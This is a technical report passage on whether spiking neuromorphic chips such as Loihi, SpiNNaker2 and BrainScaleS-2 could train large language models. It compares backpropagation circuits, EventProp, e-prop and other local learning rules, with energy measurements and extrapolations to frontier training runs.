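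| Training FLOP | Transformer | RWKV without spikes | RWKV with spikes | Loss added by spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.34 |
| 1×10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.441 | 0.26 |
| 3×10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.256 | 0.23 |
| 1×10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.23 |

The spiking models were worse at every compute budget. At 10^19 FLOP, the spiking model's loss was 3.061, which is 0.39 higher than the Transformer's, so it gave the correct token about a third less probability. Interpolating between the first two rows of the table suggests that a Transformer would reach the same loss with roughly 7×10^17 FLOP, so the spiking model needed about 14 times as much computation. Spikes account for a factor of about four, and the RWKV design accounts for the rest.

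Whether the gap closes with scale is less clear than Saunders and colleagues suggest. They report that the loss added by spikes falls steadily, from 0.34 to 0.23, but their paper gives two different sets of losses for the spiking models at the middle budgets. The table above uses the set that agrees with their individual training runs, and in that set the improvement stops after 3×10^18 FLOP. They also trained a 2.44-billion-parameter spiking model at 10^20 FLOP. Its loss of 2.76 was close to their prediction of 2.74, but the Transformer had already reached a lower loss with a tenth of the computation.

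Other results are encouraging. The best model size grows with computation at nearly the same rate as for Transformers, so a developer could divide a budget between parameters and data in much the same way. A prediction also held at ten times the largest budget used in the fit, which is the kind of evidence a company would want before paying for a bigger run. But the reference run is five million times larger still, which is much too far to extrapolate.

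Part of the loss from RWKV may also be avoidable, because spiking networks do not have to use RWKV. *SpikeDecoder* presents a fully spiking model based on the Transformer.

In the study, the neurons' firing rate rose with the number of training tokens per parameter and leveled off at about 36 percent. That is well above the 10 percent in Intel's peak-speed test of Hala Point, so a spiking chip could skip much less work when running a language model of this kind.

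### From trainable models to training hardware

Only the forward pass of training a spiking network is spiking computation, so a spiking model that can be trained with gradients can't necessarily be trained on spiking hardware. The errors in the backward pass are continuous numbers, and they also reach neurons that stayed silent. In the two-step example, the neuron never fired but received a large gradient because it was close to the threshold. A chip that saved energy by skipping silent neurons would have missed that update.

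If 36 percent of neurons fire and the layers exchange only binary spikes, a chip that skips the work for silent neurons would do roughly 57 percent of the work of a conventional one in training, compared with 36 percent in inference. Training a layer takes three matrix products of equal size. The chip can skip 64 percent of the forward product and of the product that gives the weight gradients, since a silent input contributes nothing to either. The third product, which passes the error back through the transposed weights, has to run in full. A surrogate gradient that is zero away from the threshold would allow more skipping, and Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that made gradients sparser to train more efficiently. This would work only if a large language model can learn without the skipped terms.

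Training on a spiking chip may still be possible. SpiNNaker2's programmable ARM cores could in principle run backpropagation through time, given enough memory and a way to route the errors. But NeuronSpark is no evidence that they could do so at a useful scale, because GPUs stored the model's states, applied its transposed weights and calculated every update.

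## Backpropagation on the chip itself: Loihi and SpiNNaker2

Two research teams have run backpropagation on neuromorphic chips without an outside computer calculating the weight changes. One trained a network with 164,000 weights on Intel's Loihi, the predecessor of Loihi 2, and the other trained a network with 960 weights on SpiNNaker2. On Loihi, training on one image took about 240 times as much energy as classifying it, although training needs only about three times as much arithmetic.

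### Five obstacles

Renner, Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware*, list five reasons why spiking chips have trouble with backpropagation:

- The backward pass needs the same weights as the forward pass, but a connection on the chip usually carries signals in only one direction.
- The backward pass is a different calculation, because it also uses the slope of each neuron's response.
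- The chip has to store errors separately from the neurons' activity.
- A spike has no usable derivative.
- The hardware limits how weights can change. Some chips allow no changes at all, some allow only certain rules, and almost all restrict a connection to information from the two neurons it joins.

The team used a surrogate gradient to deal with the missing derivative and built a circuit from Loihi's neurons and connections to deal with the other four obstacles. Renner and colleagues published a revised account in *Nature Communications* in 2024 and believe theirs was the first spiking network to run backpropagation entirely on a chip.

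### The circuit on Loihi

The network has 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 400 × 400 + 400 × 10 = 164,000 weights. It learned to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard set of small images. The team cropped each image to 20 × 20 pixels and made every pixel black or white, so that each input neuron either fires or stays silent. The neurons keep no potential from one step to the next, so this is in effect a conventional network whose neurons can output only 0 or 1.

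A ring of 12 neurons, called the gating chain, serves as a clock. A single spike travels around it, one neuron per step. All the other neurons have a constant input of −8,192, which keeps them far below their threshold of 1,024. When a layer's turn comes, the active neuron in the ring normally sends it an input of 8,704. That cancels the inhibition and leaves each neuron in the layer 512 short of firing. A neuron therefore fires only during its layer's turn, and only if its own weighted input exceeds 512.

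The circuit processes each training image as follows:

- In steps 1 to 3, activity passes from the input to the hidden layer and then to the output. Two extra copies of the hidden and output layers, with different thresholds, determine whether the surrogate slope of each neuron is 1 or 0. Relay neurons hold the input and hidden activity for later.
- In step 4, the circuit compares the output with the correct label. Spikes can't be negative, so one group of neurons fires for outputs that should have been on and another for outputs that should have been off.
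- In steps 5 to 7, the circuit increases weights. The error returns to the output layer while the relay neurons replay the hidden activity, and the connections between neurons that fire together become stronger. The error then passes through a reversed copy of the output weights to the hidden layer, where the same procedure adjusts the input weights.
- Step 8 is a pause, which prevents leftover activity from interfering.
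- Steps 9 to 11 repeat steps 5 to 7 with the opposite errors and decrease weights.

Each connection follows a simple rule:

Δw = (2r − 1) · 2xy

Here x and y are 1 if the neurons at the two ends of the connection fire, and 0 otherwise. The chip broadcasts r to every connection, and r is 1 in steps 5 and 7 and 0 in all others. A weight therefore rises by 2, falls by 2 or stays the same. Apart from r, the rule uses only local information. It carries out backpropagation because the gating chain brings the right activity and the right error to the two ends of the connection at the same time.

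The reversed path needs both a positive and a negative copy of the output weights to handle errors of either sign. The forward path uses three copies of each layer's weights, so the circuit has five copies of the output weights and three of the input weights, or 500,000 connections for 164,000 weights. The paper gives a total of about 200,000, which can't include all the copies. The number of neurons grows from 810 in the original network to 3,282.

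In a deeper network, every layer after the first would need five copies of its weights. A model with a trillion weights would need almost five trillion connections, which would fill 39 Hala Points, compared with the eight that could hold the weights for inference. A designer could avoid the extra forward copies by using more time steps, but would still need the reversed copies.

All copies of a weight have to stay identical, which makes Loihi's low precision harder to work around. The weights are even whole numbers from −256 to 254, so the smallest reliable change is 2. A common remedy is to round at random, so that an update of a tenth of a step becomes a full step one time in ten and small updates add up correctly on average. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes this kind of rounding for the newer chip, which calculates an update with 15 bits and rounds it to 8.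 But copies rounded independently would drift apart, so Renner and colleagues used only fixed steps. Even so, a few copies diverged because a weight of −256 has no positive counterpart on the chip, and the team had to correct them after every pass through the data.

Renner and colleagues call the method exact backpropagation in their 2024 paper. It is exact in that errors travel back through the network's real weights, whereas some alternatives use random ones. But the hidden layer receives only the sign of its error, and each update has a fixed size, so the circuit discards information about the gradient's magnitude. The researchers acknowledge they don't know whether gradient information would survive many layers.

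### The cost of training on Loihi

The network averaged 95.7 percent accuracy on MNIST after 60 passes through the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, it reached 79 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for a conventional network of the same size on the same black-and-white images.

The MNIST network occupied 81 of the chip's cores according to the paper's results section, or 96 according to its methods section. The team measured the network's energy use in three configurations. In the table, dynamic energy is what the neuromorphic cores used beyond their constant background consumption. The last column includes the energy used by everything on the circuit board.

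| Configuration | Time per image | Dynamic energy | Whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.48 ms | 0.592 mJ | 1.97 mJ |
| Full circuit with learning switched off | 0.37 ms | 0.0204 mJ | 0.38 mJ |
| Inference circuit only | 0.169 ms | 0.00249 mJ | 0.17 mJ |

Training took about nine times as long as inference and used about 240 times as much dynamic energy. Most of the difference comes from the learning engine, the part of the chip that calculates weight changes. Switching it off cut the energy by a factor of 29, and removing the backward circuit cut it by another factor of eight. For the whole board, training used only 11 times as much energy as inference, because the board's background power hardly changed.

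Renner and colleagues report that Loihi used about two orders of magnitude less power than a GPU for small batches, but its energy advantage disappeared with larger ones. When an Nvidia GTX 1660 Super trained on one image at a time, it used 19 mJ of dynamic energy per image, 32 times as much as Loihi. With batches of 100, it used 0.19 mJ per image, about a third of Loihi's figure, and was 150 times faster. The GPU needed no more time or energy for 100 images than for one, so even the larger batch probably left much of it idle.

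Small batches suit a device that has to adapt to a single user, which is the application the team has in mind. Frontier training uses very large batches. The Loihi circuit can't use batches at all, because it updates the weights after each image and has no memory for adding up gradients.

At six FLOP per weight, each image takes about a million FLOP. In a rough extrapolation at the same dynamic energy per FLOP, the reference run would use 84,000 gigawatt-hours, about 270 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A chip designed for training would use less energy, since Renner and colleagues note that Loihi does considerable work on functions their network doesn't need. But the whole MNIST experiment took only about 3.5×10^12 FLOP, 140 trillion times less than the reference run, so it is weak evidence of how the method would behave at scale.

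### EventProp

EventProp, a method that Timo Wunderlich and Christian Pehle published in 2021, lets a chip skip silent neurons in the backward pass as well, which surrogate gradients generally don't allow. It calculates how each weight affects the times at which neurons fire.

Suppose a neuron's potential starts at 0 and rises steadily by w per millisecond until it reaches a threshold of 1. If w is 0.5, the neuron fires after 2 milliseconds. If w is 0.51, it fires after about 1.96 milliseconds. The number of spikes is the same, but the spike time, 1/w, changes smoothly with w. Its slope is −1/w², which is −4 at w = 0.5. If the loss depends on spike times, backpropagation can use this slope and doesn't need a surrogate gradient.

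The neurons on SpiNNaker2 are a little more complicated. Incoming spikes add to a current I, and the potential V follows the current. If a and b are the fractions of the current and potential that remain after one step, the forward pass computes

I[t+1] = a·I[t] + the weights of the inputs that just fired

V[t+1] = b·V[t] + (1 − b)·I[t+1]

When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its potential goes back to zero. In the backward pass, time runs in reverse, and each neuron has two error variables, q for its current and p for its potential. Both start at zero at the final step and follow what mathematicians call the adjoint equations:

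q[t] = a·q[t+1] + (1 − a)·p[t+1]

p[t] = b·p[t+1] + J

The term J is zero unless the neuron fired at that point in the forward pass. If it did,

J = (p[t+1] + E) / (I − V)

where E is the error that comes back from later neurons. Each neuron k that received the spike contributes W_k·(p_k − q_k), where W_k is the weight of the connection to it. For an output neuron, E comes from the loss. The difference I − V shows how fast the potential was rising when the neuron fired. If it was rising slowly, a small change in a weight would have moved the spike a long way, so the error is larger.

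To get the gradient for a connection from neuron i to neuron j, the program adds up q_j at the times when i fired and multiplies the sum by −τ, where τ is the time constant of the current. (The SpiNNaker2 paper prints the equation for q with the two error variables swapped. This appears to be a misprint, because the forward equations imply the order above.)

Errors thus enter a neuron only at its recorded spike times, so the backward pass can be as sparse as the forward pass. In principle, the hardware has to store only the spike times and the value of I − V at each spike, instead of the neuron's whole history. But a neuron that never fires has p = 0 and q = 0 throughout, and its incoming weights receive no gradient, even if it came very close to firing. So the programmer has to choose starting weights that make enough neurons fire.

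### Training on SpiNNaker2

Gabriel Béna and colleagues put EventProp on a single SpiNNaker2 chip and presented the result in *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* at a machine-learning workshop in 2024. Four kinds of program run on different cores:

- An input program sends the spikes that represent a training example.
- A neuron program simulates a layer. It computes the equations forward and then backward, and sends errors as 32-bit floating-point numbers inside the packets that normally carry spikes.
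- A loss program compares the times of the first output spikes with the correct answer and starts the backward pass.
- An optimization program collects the gradients, runs Adam and writes the new weights back to the other cores.

The chip processes 22 examples in parallel, each on its own copy of the first three programs. A single core runs the optimization program for all of them. It reads the gradients directly from the other cores' memory, adds them, and sends a global interrupt signal when the new weights are in place. All the cores wait for this signal before starting the next batch. The training is therefore event-driven within a batch but synchronized between batches, much like training on GPUs.

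The task was to classify points in a square into three regions that form a yin-yang symbol. The network had 5 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, with 960 weights in total. A network without a hidden layer gets only about 64 percent of the points right, so the task tests whether errors reach the earlier layer. Over ten runs, accuracy on the chip closely matched that of a software simulation of the same algorithm.

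Béna and colleagues chose this small task because they used only the 128 kB of fast memory in each core. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, one core could hold the training state of about 8,000 weights. Keeping the reference model's training state in fast memory would take about 820,000 chips. The team plans to use the external memory next to the chip in future work, which would require moving more data.

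A batch took 61 milliseconds at 0.45 watts on SpiNNaker2 and 6.61 milliseconds at 13.5 watts on an Nvidia RTX 4070. SpiNNaker2 therefore used about 27 mJ per batch and the GPU 89 mJ, although the GPU was about nine times faster. The comparison omits the power used by the GPU's host computer. Including it would increase SpiNNaker2's energy advantage.

But the workload was tiny for a GPU. Even if every weight took part in all 28 time steps for 22 examples, a batch would need only about 3.5 million FLOP, and the GPU would have averaged about half a billion FLOP per second. The H100s that trained NeuronSpark reached up to 18 trillion, and even they were poorly used. A GPU needs some time and power to start each operation, and with a network this small, that overhead accounts for most of the measurement. A larger network or batch would spread the overhead over more useful work, as the Loihi team's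 GPU measurements showed. Béna and colleagues also say that firm conclusions about efficiency would require more controlled tests.

Training took much less time relative to inference than it did on Loihi. The forward pass takes about 30 milliseconds, and the backward pass and the update only double that. This is partly because the simulation advances at a fixed pace of about a millisecond per step. Béna and colleagues suggest overlapping the backward pass for one example with the forward pass for the next, which could bring the time per example back to about 30 milliseconds.

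They are cautious about scaling because their program approximates continuous time with discrete steps. They expect the resulting errors to accumulate in deep networks and over long sequences, and language models involve both. One of their proposals is to train a base model on conventional hardware and use the chip only to adapt it to new data.

### Chip-in-the-loop training on BrainScaleS-2

One compromise is to run the forward pass on the neuromorphic chip and the rest of training on an ordinary computer. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) trained networks on BrainScaleS-2 this way in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*. The computer loads weights onto the chip and sends in spikes. It then records the chip's response, uses a software model of the neurons to estimate the gradients, and loads the updated weights for the next round.

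This is especially useful for analog chips, where no two neurons behave exactly alike. The recorded response includes the chip's imperfections, so training can compensate for them. The computer can also keep precise weights in its own memory and send rounded versions to the chip. Researchers did this with IBM's TrueNorth, and it would suit BrainScaleS-2, whose synapses store only 6-bit weights.

Training with surrogate gradients requires recording each neuron's voltage about every 2 microseconds. *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Pehle, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) instead used EventProp, which needs only the spike times, and trained a network with 120 hidden neurons on the yin-yang task. EventProp needed about a sixth as much recorded data and reached 96.1 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for surrogate gradients on the same chip. In a software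 simulation, the two methods reached 97.9 and 97.6 percent, so the analog hardware still reduced accuracy somewhat.

For a frontier run, chip-in-the-loop training could move at most the forward pass off the GPUs, about a third of the arithmetic. The GPUs would still do the rest and store the training state, and the chips would need new weights after every batch. The method is better suited to a short final round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular analog chip.

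Pehle and colleagues want to run the backward pass on the chip too. They argue that very similar analog circuits could compute both the forward and backward passes, with each neuron storing its own spike times and voltage slopes. They tested EventProp in software on networks with about a million parameters and found it no worse than surrogate gradients, but their hardware experiment used a single chip with 512 neurons.

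### Engineering limits and design limits

More recent work has not always used larger networks. *A Multiplication-Free Spike-Time Learning Algorithm and its Efficient FPGA Implementation* (Mirsadeghi, Mirbagheri and Kheradpisheh, 2026) describes a method that sends errors backward as positive or negative spikes, with larger errors arriving earlier, so the circuit can pass them back through the weights without multiplying. The FPGA network has 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 1,880 weights. The paper's 96.5 percent accuracy on MNIST comes from a larger network simulated in software.

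Loihi 2 should be better at backpropagation than the original Loihi. Its spikes can carry 24-bit messages, according to *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), so a circuit could send the size of an error as well as its sign. But the weights still have only 8 bits, and researchers have had trouble using the chip's learning features. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, software limitations let the chip write each learned pattern only once, while the full learning rule ran in simulation. *Unsupervised Sparse Coding-based Spiking Neural Network for Real-time Spike Sorting* (2025) reports that Loihi 2 doesn't support the layer-by-layer rules its method needs, so the team trained the network on an ordinary processor.

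Better engineering could solve some of these problems. Intel could improve Loihi 2's software and build a more efficient learning engine. Programmers could divide Adam among many SpiNNaker2 cores, because EventProp doesn't require Adam to run on a single core. Chips could also have wider registers for adding up small updates. The missing derivative is no longer a serious obstacle, since surrogate gradients and EventProp get around it.

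A design with strictly local memory requires a second, reversed set of weights, and better engineering won't change that. SpiNNaker2 is more flexible because its cores store a layer's weights as an ordinary matrix, which a program can read by row or by column.

Large batches also conflict with the chips' event-driven design, because they make the chips stop and wait for one another at every update. Faster links would shorten the wait but not remove it.

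SpiNNaker2 handles batches and precise updates with fairly conventional parts: programmable ARM cores, floating-point arithmetic and direct access to other cores' memory. Other designers could add the same parts, but their chips would lose some of their energy advantage over ordinary processors. To keep all memory local, researchers would have to replace backpropagation with a learning method that doesn't send detailed errors back through the network.

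## Local learning rules: e-prop and the NeuroTrain benchmark

Local learning rules suit neuromorphic chips better than backpropagation does, because each connection can adjust its weight using nearby signals. But nobody has shown that such a rule can train a language model as well as backpropagation. On large image-recognition tasks, the alternatives that nearly match backpropagation still pass detailed errors back from layer to layer.

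*NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) defines the two senses in which researchers call a learning rule "local". A rule is local in space if it updates each connection using only the activity of the two neurons that connection joins, plus at most a signal broadcast to the whole network, without waiting for a full backward pass. It is local in time if it uses only the current step and a small running memory. The paper classifies 34 supervised rules for spiking networks, 11 of which are local in both senses.

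### Spike timing and reward

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) uses the least information. It looks only at when the two neurons fire. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the connection gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the connection gets weaker:

Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first

Δw = −A₋ · e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ, often about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect fades. With A₊ = 0.01 and τ = 20 ms, a spike that comes 10 ms before the receiver fires adds 0.006 to the weight, and one that comes 40 ms before adds 0.001.

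STDP strengthens inputs that regularly precede a neuron's firing, so neurons come to respond to recurring patterns. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) cites a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons that learned to classify the MNIST digits this way with 95 percent accuracy. But the rule doesn't take into account whether firing was the right response, and it sends no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Researchers therefore usually train one layer and freeze it before training the next. According to Caviglia and colleagues, this works for up to about five layers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, remains well below that of networks trained with surrogate gradients.

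Three-factor rules add a signal about success. For a connection from neuron i to neuron j,

Δw_ji ∝ e_ji · M

The eligibility trace e_ji is a fading record of recent activity at the connection, and M is a reward or error signal. The trace lets the rule handle a delay between the activity and the signal. If a robot receives a reward a second after a good movement, the connections that took part still have a raised trace, and the reward strengthens them. But every connection in the network receives the same reward signal, so it also strengthens those that were active by coincidence. Rules that combine STDP with a reward have so far worked only in shallow networks on simple tasks.

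### One e-prop update

E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, gives each neuron its own error signal. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, describe its parts. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the update is

Δw_ji = −η · Σ_t L_j[t] · ψ_j[t] · x_i[t]

where

- x_i is a fading count of the sender's spikes. At each step it keeps a fraction λ of its old value and adds 1 if neuron i fired.
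- ψ_j is the surrogate slope, which is large when the receiver's potential is near its threshold. The product ψ_j · x_i is the eligibility trace.
- L_j is the learning signal, the sum over all outputs k of B_jk · (y_k − y*_k). This is the difference between each actual output y_k and its target y*_k, multiplied by a feedback weight B_jk.
- η is the step size.

If the output neurons also leak, the trace needs one more running average.

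The neuron from the surrogate-gradient example had a weight of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and λ = 0.9. Its input fires at both of two steps, and the neuron stays silent. Here it sits in a hidden layer below two outputs, A and B, and the network has to answer at step 2. The network gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, but A is correct.

- The spike count x is 1 at step 1 and 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 at step 2.
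- The potential at step 2 is 0.95, so the surrogate slope is 0.99 and the eligibility trace is 1.88.
- The output errors are 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for A and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 for B. If the feedback weights are 0.6 and −0.4, the learning signal is 0.6 × (−0.7) + (−0.4) × 0.7 = −0.70.
- With η = 0.1, the weight changes by −0.1 × (−0.70) × 1.88 = 0.13.

The weight rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If the same input comes again, the potential reaches 1.20 at step 2 and the neuron fires.

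Backpropagation through time would give the same factor of 1.9, but it would have to store both inputs and work backward. E-prop already has the factor at step 2 and can discard the input from step 1.

E-prop is less exact in estimating how much each hidden neuron contributed to the error. The correct feedback weights would be the neuron's outgoing weights to A and B, but these transposed weights are hard to supply on spiking chips, and many versions of e-prop use fixed random numbers instead. If the neuron in the example suppressed A, a feedback weight of +0.6 would make it suppress A more often. Training can still succeed because the forward weights tend to adapt until the random feedback points in a useful direction.

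E-prop also ignores effects that pass through other hidden neurons. If one neuron's spike at step 2 makes a second neuron fire at step 50, and that causes an error, backpropagation through time traces the error back through the second neuron to the first, but e-prop credits only the second. E-prop can bridge long delays when a single neuron holds the memory, for example in a slowly changing threshold, but not when the memory passes from neuron to neuron. Language models depend on such chains, both between layers and between distant words.

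In the experiments that Al Mubasher and Awad review, e-prop trained recurrent networks to recognize speech sounds, weigh a series of cues and play two Atari games. It performed nearly as well as backpropagation through time on these tasks. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues simulated up to two million neurons, but these simulations measured how fast the software runs. Their hardest learning task was a version of MNIST recorded with an event camera, a sensor that reports changes in brightness. In one of their easier tasks, training only the output weights was enough, so success there is little evidence that e-prop can train hidden neurons.

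### What locality saves

The memory saving depends on sequence length. For the layer of 1,000 neurons and 2,000 steps discussed earlier, backpropagation through time stores about two million values. If all the neurons are connected to each other, e-prop stores at most one trace for each of the million connections, however long the sequence is. With the simplest neurons, it needs only one spike count per sending neuron, because the rest of the trace depends only on the receiving neuron.

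Large batches can reverse the memory saving, because each training example needs its own traces. If a recurrent model with a trillion weights kept a 16-bit trace for every connection and processed 512 texts in parallel, the traces would fill about 1,000 TB, compared with 16 TB for the usual training state. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues avoid this extra memory use by processing the examples in a batch one after another, which takes longer.

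Their version of e-prop also goes back to storing some history, to save computation. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire about three times a second, so a simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds goes through about 3,000 steps between two spikes. The software updates a connection only when a spike arrives there, because updating every connection at every step would be mostly wasted work. Until the spike arrives, it stores the receiving neuron's learning signals and slopes.

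Fixed feedback weights remove the need for matching copies of the forward weights, which were a major burden in the backpropagation circuit on Loihi. But they also take up space. A neuron in an MNIST network needs ten feedback weights, one for each digit. In a language model with a 100,000-token vocabulary, it would need 100,000, unless the designer compressed them or generated them afresh each time.

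Broadcasting the error also lets all layers update at once. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that this cuts the backward time for a small image network from 3.45 to 0.24 milliseconds per update, if the hardware can work on all layers in parallel. The layers still have to wait for the output error. Some rules avoid this wait by broadcasting the correct answer, which is known from the start, but that signal doesn't show how far off the network was.

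None of this reduces the traffic between copies of a model, which still have to combine their weight changes at every update. If the rule uses Adam, as e-prop did in one of the tests by Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues, the hardware must still store the optimizer's running averages.

### The NeuroTrain benchmark

Research groups usually test their learning rules on different networks, with different data and different amounts of tuning, so the published accuracies are hard to compare. NeuroTrain, released in May 2026, surveys training methods and provides open software that runs them under the same conditions.

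Caviglia and colleagues tested a representative set of the rules they surveyed, including e-prop, on eight datasets. Four contain ordinary images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. Three come from event cameras, and one contains spoken digits. The software combined each rule with fully connected, recurrent and small convolutional networks, leaving out combinations that don't work. Each experiment ran for 20 passes through the data and included ten attempts to find good settings. The experiments took about 850 GPU-hours in total. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is roughly 290,000 times that.

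The published results cover test accuracy but don't compare memory use, so they can't show how much memory a local rule saves over backpropagation through time. Caviglia and colleagues also say that the accuracies are not a definitive ranking. That caution is especially justified for e-prop, because the benchmark tests it on a single recurrent layer of 512 neurons instead of a network with several hidden layers, so a difference in accuracy could come from the network as much as from the rule.

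The networks are also too small to provide much evidence about frontier training. The fully connected MNIST network has about 200,000 weights. The recurrent network for gestures has about 34 million, but nearly all of them connect the camera's pixels to the first layer. A learning rule could train these networks well and still fail in a model with dozens of layers.

According to the paper's survey section, rules closer to backpropagation through time tend to keep more of its accuracy but give up some locality, usually in space. One group of methods runs ordinary backpropagation through the layers at each time step and uses traces only to carry information forward in time. Memory use then stays constant as the sequence gets longer. This approach could suit a programmable chip such as SpiNNaker2, but not one with strictly local memory.

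### The largest models trained without standard backpropagation

Early attempts to scale up biologically plausible learning rules went badly. The best-known test, from 2018, used ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Al Mubasher and Awad report that target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error, failed on ImageNet. Feedback alignment, which sends errors back layer by layer through random weights, reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy.

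Later methods do much better on the same images:

| Method | How errors reach the layers | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | From the output to each of three blocks, through fixed random weights | ViT-Tiny | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Same | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | From the output to each of three blocks, through small trained networks | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% |
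| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | Same | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Weight Mirror | Layer by layer, through learned backward weights | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | Layer by layer, through separate backward weights | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The last two methods nearly match backpropagation because they work almost the same way. They solve the problem of keeping two identical sets of weights, but errors still travel through every layer in order, and the machine still has to store the activations.

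The first four rows come from Lin and colleagues, who argue that random feedback fails in deep networks because it is the same for every input. In backpropagation, a hidden neuron's effect on the output depends on which other neurons are active. Their method therefore attaches a small two-layer network to each block and trains it to predict the correct answer from the block's activity. The derivative of this network then replaces the random weights.

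In the ImageNet tests, however, each of the three blocks used ordinary backpropagation internally. The accuracy gap with full backpropagation grows as the blocks get smaller. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ResNet-32 reached 68.0 percent with backpropagation, 55.4 percent when Lin and colleagues divided it into four blocks, and 50.5 percent when they divided it into 16. The models are also small. ViT-Tiny, a Transformer for images, has about six million parameters in its standard form.

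Other researchers let the network settle into the right error signals. In equilibrium propagation, the network first runs with a fixed input until its activity stops changing. A small force β then pushes the outputs towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. The rule for each connection is

Δw_ij ∝ (1/β) · (s_i·s_j after the push − s_i·s_j before it)

where s_i and s_j are the activities of the two neurons. In the limit of a very small push, these local changes follow the true gradient. Predictive coding has a similar property under certain assumptions. Each layer tries to predict the activity of another, special neurons hold the prediction error, and each weight changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the activity at the other end.

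Local signals can therefore reproduce backpropagation's result, but the network has to settle into a stable state for each training example. If that took 50 rounds, the network would do the work of 50 forward passes, while the backward pass it avoids takes only about as much work as two. Analog circuits might settle quickly by themselves, which is one reason this approach interests hardware designers. So far, equilibrium propagation has reached an error rate of 11.7 percent on CIFAR-10, and Al Mubasher and Awad say that extensions approach backpropagation on a reduced-size version of ImageNet.

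In the forward-forward method, the network processes one example with the correct label and one with a wrong label, and each layer learns to respond strongly to the first and weakly to the second. The method needs no backward pass or settling phase. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026) used a related method to train a five-layer network to 95 percent accuracy on MNIST, the same as the STDP network mentioned earlier.

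Researchers have done fewer experiments with language. The language Transformers in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) are much larger than any of the image networks above. An optical device used scattered light to multiply the output error by random weights, and sent the result directly as feedback to between 328 and 339 million of their parameters. Training was stable, but the researchers trained the final layer, with about 1 percent of the parameters, on its ordinary gradient because this helped the rest of the model adapt to the optical feedback. The reference model has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the optically trained part.

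*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) gives some idea of how much removing backpropagation through time raises a model's loss. With it, the model had a loss of about 0.65 on English text. Without it, the loss on the English side of a translation task was between 0.75 and 1.05, and the model could no longer match concepts between languages. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the developers had not adapted the model to this kind of training. The loss seems to be per letter, so the gap for a four-letter token would be between 0.4 and 1.6. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, spikes added only 0.23 to the loss per token at the largest budget.

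Al Mubasher and Awad propose a test of whether this has changed. A strictly local rule would have to match backpropagation on full ImageNet, or on language modeling at the scale of GPT models, with a comparable amount of computation. In August 2026 they found no rule that had done so.

They also suggest that backpropagation became dominant partly because it suits GPUs. This helps explain why local rules run slowly and have attracted less research. It doesn't directly explain why they are less accurate even with enough time on a GPU, although more research might have produced better rules. The search for better rules may also become faster. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes software that builds candidate rules from simple products of weights and activities and learns how much each product should count.

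### The argument from the brain

The most optimistic argument for local learning is that brains already do it. Rajendran and colleagues put the human brain's power at about 20 watts. They write that its neurons fire sparsely and only in response to events, which lets it learn through local changes at synapses while using very little energy. Over 20 years, 20 watts is 3.5 megawatt-hours, nearly 90,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4. If a brain can learn language with that little energy, some physical process must be able to do so without a GPU cluster.

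This is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show which learning rule to put on a chip. Neuroscientists have observed STDP and the effects of reward signals, but they don't know how these combine to teach a person to speak, and they still disagree about whether the brain uses something like backpropagation. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) shows that a simulated brain circuit can acquire simple language without backpropagation. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about how humans process language, which is far from a method for training a large model.

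The 20-watt figure for the brain also leaves out much of its training. Patel and colleagues describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives animals innate abilities, such as detecting threats. A language model starts from random weights, without the hundreds of millions of years of selection that shaped a child's brain.

The brain and a language model also learn different things. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would encounter about 365 million words, while a dense model in the reference run would process about 83 trillion tokens. The brain clearly learns more from each word. But nobody expects a person to absorb a large part of the internet, so the brain's example can't show that a local rule would learn that much text as well as backpropagation does.

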